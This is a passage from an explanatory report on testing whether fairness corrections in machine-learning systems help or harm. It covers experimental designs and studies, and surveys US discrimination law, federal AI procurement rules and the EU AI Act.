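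AEquity can also indicate whether to collect more data from every group or mainly from one. Gulamali and colleagues report that using it to guide data collection for chest X-rays narrowed the gap in AUC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis, though their detailed results are more mixed.

| Diagnosis | AUC for white patients, before and after | AUC for Black patients, before and after | Reduction in the gap |
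|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 91% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 29% |

For the first two diagnoses, the model improved for both groups. The other two results look like levelling down. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients, and for consolidation, the model got worse for everyone.

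A difference between groups is also weak evidence that a label is wrong. In a national health survey, AEquity detected differences between Black and white people when the label was death within one or five years. Deaths are hard to misrecord, so the differences may come from real variation in how people fall ill. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot identify the cause of a difference, and that anyone who uses it to reject a label must still find a better one. They did not test the X-ray labels for bias because they lacked more reliable diagnoses to compare them with.

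## How can one tell whether a correction has caused harm?

The basic test is to run a system with and without the correction on the same people, keeping everything else the same, and compare both sets of decisions with trusted labels. Amsterdam's pilot did not meet this standard because both the applicants and the model changed.

Suppose a system makes 160 wrong decisions about 1,000 people, and a correction reduces that number to 120. These totals don't show how the correction affected each person.

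| | Right with the correction | Wrong with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 815 | 25 |
| Wrong without it | 65 | 95 |

The correction fixed 65 errors and created 25. If the 25 newly misjudged people come mainly from one group, the correction has introduced a bias, even though total errors fell by 40. Testing both versions on the same 1,000 people also makes the comparison more precise. Chance alone would typically move the net change of 40 by about 9, compared with about 15 if each version had judged a different 1,000 people.

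### Why the original labels can mislead

A test on biased training records can reject a good correction or approve a bad one. In the earlier training-course example, 60 of the 100 people in group B would do well, but only 40 had passed the exam because of unfair marking. The model selected those 40, and a designer then made it select 20 more.

| Group B | Errors according to the exam results | True errors |
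|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 20 |
| Correction adds 20 capable people | 20 | 0 |
| Correction adds 20 unsuitable people | 20 | 40 |

The two corrections look identical on the exam results. A designer would reject both if unwilling to lose accuracy, or approve both if willing to accept 20 errors in exchange for equal selection rates.

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) found both mistakes in an experiment on 7,040 students from an online science course. They subtracted a penalty from every man's result in the training data, so some men who had passed were now labelled as failing. They then tested several corrections on both the altered and the original labels.

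Removing sex from the inputs seemed to work well when judged on the altered labels, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the original labels. So did *massaging*, which changes the training labels of borderline cases until both groups have the same success rate. Switching the model's least certain predictions to equalise selection rates seemed to work poorly on the altered labels but was one of the two best corrections on the original ones.

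### The four-way comparison

Comparing a system with and without a correction measures the correction's effect on one set of data. To measure the effect of the biased data as well, researchers need clean data. They train the system on each dataset with and without the correction, then test all four versions on the same people, using trusted labels. The figures below are invented.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 people | No correction | With the correction | Effect of the correction |
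|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| Biased data | 160 | 120 | −40 |
| Effect of the biased data | +60 | +5 | |

Without a correction, the biased data add 60 wrong decisions. The correction adds 15 on clean data and removes 40 on biased data. The difference between those two effects is the *interaction*:

−40 − (+15) = −55.

If the biased data and the correction acted independently, there would be 100 + 60 + 15 = 175 wrong decisions. The actual number is 120, or 55 fewer, because the correction partly cancels the bias in the data.

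The corrected system still makes 20 more wrong decisions than an uncorrected system with clean data. How many of these are due to the data and how many to the correction depends on which is counted first. If one counts the data first, the data add 60 wrong decisions and the correction removes 40. If one counts the correction first, it adds 15 and the data add 5.

While the data remain biased, the correction prevents 40 wrong decisions and is worth keeping, unless the errors it creates are much more serious than those it fixes. If someone repairs the data, the designer should remove the correction, because it would then do harm.

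### Building a test by adding bias

Few organisations have an unbiased version of their own data, so researchers often start with labels they trust and add a known bias to the training data. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this, which treats the available data as a distorted record of a fair world that nobody can observe directly. A correction succeeds if the resulting model makes accurate predictions about that world.

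The effect of biased data depends on whether successes are mislabelled or missing. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of success. If the records show half of their group's successes as failures, their chance appears to be 40%. If half of the successes are missing instead, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the chance appears to be 67%. A model that selects everyone above 50% would reject this person in the first case but not in the second.

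Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, wrote a program that runs such tests:

1. The user supplies or generates data with labels that the program treats as true.
2. The program sets part of the data aside for testing.
3. It adds a chosen bias to the training part only, for example by deleting some of one group's successes.
4. It trains a model with a correction and another without.
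5. It compares both models with the untouched test labels, then repeats the process with more or less bias.

The researchers strongly recommend artificial data unless the user understands the biases in the real data well.

They used the program to see how much data is needed for a fairness constraint to recover the best decision rule when one group's successes are missing, since Blum and Stangl's proof assumes unlimited data. In the simulation, the smaller group made up 20% of the population and the best rule was wrong for 40% of people. The researchers imposed equalized odds and measured how often the corrected model agreed with the best rule, averaged over 50 simulations and all levels of bias.

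| Training examples | Agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the smaller group's successes deleted, only about three of those successes would have remained, and the corrected model agreed with the best rule for only about 64% of that group. With 3,000 examples, the uncorrected model was closer to the best rule when 20% or fewer of the successes were missing, and the corrected model was closer when more were. With 30,000 examples, the correction helped at almost every level of bias, but it failed to recover the best rule when the groups had different true success rates.

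In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested more corrections on one artificial and four real data sets. They created 110 combinations of missing records and wrong labels for each data set and trained every model five times on each combination. Many corrected models became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and in many cases an uncorrected model was fairer. Reweighting was one of the few corrections that remained stable. One of the real data sets was COMPAS, whose supposedly clean labels were based on arrests.

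### Which corrections suit which bias

Legast and colleagues avoided the best-known data sets and chose student records in which men and women had similar pass rates. They added three kinds of bias, whose results appear from left to right in the table below. First, they gave some students wrong labels. Second, they randomly removed successful men and unsuccessful women. Third, they removed mostly weaker men, as if only the stronger ones had applied.

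| Correction | Men's results lowered | Successful men and unsuccessful women removed | Mostly weaker men removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Helped | Came close to the clean result | Came close to the clean result |
| Removing sex from the inputs | Helped | Came close to the clean result | Came close to the clean result |
| Massaging | Helped | Added significant unfairness | Added significant unfairness |
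| Switching uncertain predictions to equalise selection rates | Came close to the clean result | Added significant unfairness | Added significant unfairness |
| Switching predictions at random to equalise error rates | Little effect or harm | Little effect or harm | Little effect or harm |

The table shows the overall pattern, but individual data sets sometimes differed, as the science course did. Massaging can correct in the wrong direction because it only ever improves the labels of the group that the designer considers disadvantaged. When that group's weaker members are missing from the records, the group already looks better than it is, and massaging adds to the error.

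The amount of bias also mattered. In a balanced set of students, switching uncertain predictions reduced accuracy when the labels were slightly biased, but it was the best correction when the bias was moderate or high. The invented table shows the same kind of interaction.

Legast and colleagues found that several corrections made models both fairer and more accurate when they tested the models against the original labels. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from testing on biased data. But they chose data in which the groups succeed about equally often, which favours corrections that aim for equal selection rates. In the diabetes example, where the groups' risks differ, aiming for equal selection rates led to worse decisions even with accurate data.

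Other projects create artificial data in which the source of the bias is known. *FairSelect* (2026) uses simulated clinical data sets that each contain a particular problem, such as a measurement that reads differently for one group. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates the loan application process, with adjustable biases against one group.

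### Data with two sets of labels

Added bias may not resemble real prejudice. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) instead pairs students' real exam results with labels based on people's biased guesses about the same students. To produce these guesses, volunteers read short profiles of eight students, ranked them by expected performance and guessed their marks (Lenders, 2024, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*). Some volunteers first saw examples or statistics that suggested boys do worse at school.

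One can create the biased labels by marking the bottom two students in each set of eight as failing and the top two as passing, and keeping the exam results for the other four.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 | 346 |
| Passed, but have a biased label of "fail" | 54 | 105 |
| Failed, but have a biased label of "pass" | 17 | 7 |

The biased labels therefore fail 30% of the boys who passed the exam and 15% of the girls who did.

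A study by Lenders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on the exam results. Massaging and a method that adds a fairness constraint during training had both seemed effective when judged on the biased labels. On the exam results, both narrowed the gap between boys' and girls' pass rates but made predictions less accurate than no correction at all, because the additional boys they predicted would pass were often the wrong ones. A third method, which looks for students whose labels differ from those of similar students of the other sex, worked well with one type of model.

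In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten corrections on the same students. They also found, as Legast and colleagues note, that some corrections that did well on the biased labels did worse on the exam results.

Among boys who studied for less than two hours a week, 36% had passed but received a "fail" label from the volunteers, compared with 16% of other boys. A simple simulation that failed boys at random would spread these errors evenly, so a correction that worked there might not identify the mislabelled boys in the volunteers' data. Lenders also warns that developers who invent their own test data may build in the assumptions that their correction relies on.

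Paired labels also have limits. The data set covers only 856 students, exam marks can themselves be biased, and online volunteers who read eight profiles may not judge as teachers or employers do. Few data sets have paired labels, so researchers still need simulations to test other kinds of decision.

### What to measure

A single fairness score can conceal most of the harm a correction does. An evaluation should include at least the following.

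| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each kind of error in each group | Who gained and who lost |
| Results for groups that the correction did not target | Bias that has moved elsewhere |
| Intersections of groups, such as non-white women | Harm that averages hide |
| Other measures of fairness | One gap closing while another opens |
| Scores as well as final decisions | Differences that matter when a person reads the score |
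| Several training runs | Changes that are due to chance |

Suppose the 1,000 people in the four-way comparison belong to two groups of 500. On biased data, the uncorrected system makes 50 wrong decisions about group A and 110 about group B. The corrected system makes 65 about group A and 55 about group B. The total falls by 40 and the gap shrinks from 60 to 10, but the corrected system makes 15 more wrong decisions about group A. This would be levelling down if group B had gained nothing.

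Better overall results can also hide harm to groups that the correction did not target. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports tests of language models before and after training to remove gender bias. Overall results for other characteristics improved, but in ambiguous situations the models became significantly less fair on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Correcting several biases one after another may not solve this. Chand and colleagues suggest starting with the biases that are least connected to the others. Chen and colleagues chose to correct for two characteristics at once, because a later correction can undo an earlier one. For example, new weights for race can disturb the weights that balanced the data by sex. A designer who corrects biases in sequence should therefore repeat every measurement after each step.

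Chen and colleagues measure bias across intersecting groups as the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. In the earlier example of selection by sex and race, this difference stayed at 30 points after the correction, because white women replaced white men at the top and non-white women remained at the bottom.

Defrance and colleagues point out that bias is harder to detect in smaller subgroups. If an auditor divides 1,000 people into 24 equal subgroups, each has about 42 members. Even if every subgroup had the same true error rate of 20%, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 24 percentage points by chance alone. An auditor should compare the observed difference with this figure rather than with zero.

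Training also involves chance, so researchers should train several pairs of models, one with the correction and one without, using the same training sample within each pair. If the corrected models in five pairs make 31, 35, 38, 44 and 52 fewer wrong decisions, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the results range from 60 fewer to 30 more, the correction could make the one model that an organisation uses worse, even if it reduces wrong decisions on average.

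### Running an uncorrected version silently

An organisation that uses a corrected system can keep the uncorrected version running alongside it. Both versions score every new case from the same inputs, but only the corrected one influences the decision. The organisation stores the uncorrected version's scores for later comparison.

For yes-or-no decisions, comparing the two versions requires trusted labels only for the cases on which they disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If the correction fixes 65 errors and creates 25 in every 1,000 cases, finding the truth about those 90 cases is enough to calculate the net effect. Staff who check these cases should not know which version gave which answer.

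When the corrected version refuses a loan that the uncorrected one would have granted, selective labels prevent the lender from seeing whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender could approve a random sample of such applications and follow the results, although some of the borrowers may default. In welfare investigations, staff could check everyone either version flags, though some of these checks would be needless.

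A silent version also has no effect on the world. An uncorrected policing model that directs no patrols cannot start a feedback loop, and judges cannot react to a score they never see. To measure such effects, an organisation would have to randomly assign cases or districts to the two versions and let both influence real decisions.

### Models that outsiders cannot compare

Companies that sell access to language models often release only the finished version. Outsiders can still measure its current biases, for example by changing the name on a CV, and can compare one release with the next. But they cannot tell what a correction contributed to any difference, because successive releases may also differ in size, pretraining text and other parts of post-training. Even comparing the same model before and after post-training does not isolate the effect of the steps meant to reduce bias.

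The direction of a bias can suggest that a correction caused it, but doesn't prove it. The pretrained models in the hiring experiments already slightly favoured women, and selective records can reverse a bias without any correction.

Outsiders can properly test corrections they add themselves, such as an instruction to ignore gender, because they can switch these on and off. They can also apply a correction to an open model and measure its effect. If it causes harm there, the test shows that such a correction can be harmful, but not that a particular company's was. To test the company's own correction, the company would have to retrain its model without the steps meant to reduce bias, keep everything else the same, and let outsiders test both versions.

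## Which of the two do researchers and lawmakers treat as the greater danger?

Researchers disagree about whether flawed data or corrections are more dangerous, partly because they study different systems. Lawmakers disagree too. The US federal government has acted mainly against corrections since 2025, while the European Union has passed rules that will require developers of many systems to look for bias in their data and reduce it.

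### Flawed data as the main danger

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. Their term "dirty data" includes records of false arrests and planted evidence, as well as crime figures that officers had manipulated. Chicago fed records from a period of unlawful policing directly into its predictive system. Such records are hard to clean because nobody keeps a list of which arrests were false.

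However, the study did not measure how much these records changed any forecast, and some programs rely mostly on crimes that victims report. The Los Angeles trial also found no significant change in the racial mix of arrests, although it compared the algorithm only with human analysts.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, because it learns from earlier decisions or from records that cover some groups poorly. They also thought American law would often fail to stop this, because an employer can defend a hiring model by showing that it predicts job performance, even if past prejudice affected the performance ratings.

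Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can rerun a model's decision with a different applicant, which is impossible with a manager's decision. Doing so requires access to the model and its data, which companies often refuse to give.

### Model design as a danger of its own

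In June 2020, a program called PULSE, which makes sharp pictures of faces from blurred ones, turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the program made everyone look white because its training pictures showed mostly white people. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that the harms of machine learning do not all come from biased data sets. LeCun answered that he had never meant that data were the only cause, and listed others, including a model's structure, its training objective and how people use it.

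An invented example shows why data and design are hard to separate. Suppose that 80% of a program's training pictures show white people, and that the program must reconstruct a face from a blurred picture that could equally well show a white or a Black person. If it picks at random from the possible faces it has learned, it will produce a white face 80% of the time. If it always returns the most likely face, it will produce a white face every time, because its design amplifies the imbalance in the data.

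Sara Hooker argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that ordinary engineering choices can have this effect. One example is compression, which removes parts of a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Compression may barely change overall accuracy but greatly increase errors on unusual cases. If a test set has 950 common cases and 50 rare ones, ten extra errors lower accuracy by one percentage point, but if all ten fall on the rare cases, the error rate for those cases rises by 20 points.

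Hooker argues that designers often can't solve the problem by balancing their data so that rare cases are no longer rare, because they would need to know every relevant characteristic of every person in it. Changing the design may be more practical. Hooker's argument doesn't make corrections look more dangerous, because compression is not a correction. It does mean that errors can have a cause other than the source data or a correction.

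### Corrections as the main danger

Corbett-Davies and Goel, the best-known critics of formal fairness rules, argue that these rules often harm the groups they are meant to protect. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a related criticism of levelling down, but they want designers to raise standards for the worse-off group rather than stop correcting. The best reply to both is that wrong records can make a correction look harmful when it is not, as in Blum and Stangl's example.

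Other critics object that corrections impose political preferences. President Trump took this view in his July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an "existential threat to reliable AI". Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, as in the Gemini case, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races.

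The examples are evidence that corrections can produce false or unequal results, although the order gives no figures for how often this happens. There is also evidence that post-training can add political preferences unrelated to diversity, such as the strong preference for China in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

But an uncorrected model is not neutral, because its training text contains preferences too. The order also counts the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. Whether either affects hiring or policing is partly a factual question, so a developer who trained a model to avoid them would also be imposing a preference.

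Some researchers object to bias in either direction. Gao and colleagues found that newer language models tend to favour Black candidates, and they conclude that neither this nor the earlier preference for white candidates is desirable.

### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

American employment law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex (*disparate treatment*) and using a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group much more than another without a good enough reason (*disparate impact*).

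| | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Must the employer have intended to treat groups differently? | Yes | No |
| Example | Setting a lower pass mark for one race | Using a test that one race passes less often and that does not predict job performance |
| Bias that it usually covers | A correction that uses race or sex | Source-data bias |

As Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains, the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a school diploma and test scores that kept many Black workers out of better jobs, without showing that the work required them. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

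An applicant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity. A hiring model trained on a less biased label could be such an alternative.

An applicant making a disparate-impact claim does not have to prove that the training data were wrong. A correction can also lead to such a claim, for example if removing an input makes a model reject more women.

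### Ricci v. DeStefano

The Supreme Court considered the conflict between the two rules in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral promotion exams.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

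The city could promote only the highest scorers, none of whom were Black. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment and won by five votes to four.

The majority held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Unequal pass rates were not enough, and the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparity. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had such evidence. The written part counted for 60% of the score because of an old union agreement, and nobody had shown that this was a good way to choose leaders.

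The justices disagreed partly about whether the exam results were flawed data. If the exams measured ability well, throwing out the results harmed people who had earned promotion, but if they didn't, keeping the results would have harmed capable candidates whom the exams underrated.

The majority in *Ricci* said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it. This leaves room to choose a better label or drop a misleading input before using a hiring model. Changing the model's outputs by race is much riskier legally, and since 1991 Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race or sex. *Ricci* does not settle whether an employer may reweight training data by race and then apply the resulting model identically to everyone.

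Lawyers also disagree about what an employer can do after finding bias in a model. Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that *Ricci* could make it risky to change a model once its results are known. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the law allows employers to audit a model and stop using it for future decisions. In her view, New Haven's mistake was to take away results that candidates had already worked for.

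### The order against disparate-impact enforcement

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. His order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, argues that these rules all but force employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. An employer that equalises selection rates without asking why they differ may indeed introduce an error, as in the training-course example.

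But the order also states that unequal outcomes create a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination. That overstates the law, because employers can defend a practice by showing business necessity, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* points out. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of campaign groups, titled its reply *Trump’s Executive Order: Fundamentally Misunderstanding the Law*.

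A president can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue employers themselves. But they have lost much of the government's help. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates workers' complaints, told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a former Amazon driver challenged this decision, but a judge dismissed the case that November because the driver lacked standing. The judge suggested that the driver sue Amazon instead.

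Federal agencies can still act against disparate treatment. In practice, a correction that openly uses race can lead to a federal investigation, while a model that has learned prejudice from its data probably won't unless someone can show intent.

### The Workday case

In the most important private lawsuit about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claim. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

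Workday sells software to employers and does not hire their staff, but the court accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent because they may have delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to its software (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

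On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on which parts of an expanded complaint could go ahead.

| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Discrimination under California law, which the plaintiffs base on race, sex and age | Can proceed, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from California |
| Disability discrimination through clues such as medical leave | Can proceed |
| Disparate impact on an Asian American applicant | Dismissed, because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it |
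| Workday's liability for screening its own job applicants | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it |

At this stage, the court is asking only whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if true, and it has not found that the software is biased. Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way.

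An earlier order in the case may make it harder to find out whether there is a bias and where it comes from. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, which the judge found it did not control. It did have to provide its own workforce reports to the government, because it uses the same tools on its own applicants. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to test more, but it also keeps the best evidence from applicants the tools reject.

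### Rules for AI that the US government buys

The July 2025 order on AI applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its judgments, for example by publishing the standing instructions it gives the model.

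The neutrality rule covers intentional judgments, so it applies more naturally to corrections than to prejudice that a model learns from its training text. The truthfulness rule could cover any correction or learned prejudice that leads to false answers.

In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how to apply the order and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, details of post-training and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. The guidance does not require testing the model with and without its corrections. It expires in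 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and weakly scrutinising existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for many agencies, has proposed a stricter contract clause. Its first draft, in March 2026, required contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the neutrality and truthfulness principles. The June draft requires them to ensure compliance (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*).

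GSA's June draft no longer mentions DEI, but according to Venable (2026), it bans contractors from intentionally adding ideological judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning or instructions to the model. BSA, a software industry group, told the agency that the requirements are infeasible and that contractors often can't impose terms on the companies that develop the models. The June notice asked for comments and did not create a binding rule.

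### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The requirement applies especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as in the policing feedback loop. Developers must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some kinds of policing.

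These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Already in force |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
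| Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a biased hiring model could stay in use without ever meeting those duties.

The permission matters because European privacy law normally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. A developer who can't use such data may be unable to tell whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. Amsterdam could compare applicants by nationality, which the law doesn't class as sensitive, but nationality is a poor indicator of ethnicity for people born in the Netherlands.

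The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI, without obliging them to look for bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers kept the requirement that the data be strictly necessary (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Anyone who uses the permission must show that other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must also protect the sensitive data, not pass them to anyone else, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

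These safeguards protect privacy, but they could make harmful corrections harder to detect. Outside auditors can't receive the sensitive data under this permission. A developer that deletes the data once a correction appears to work may be unable to check later whether it still works on new applicants. Article 10 requires developers to reduce the biases they find, but does not specifically require them to compare the system with and without the correction.
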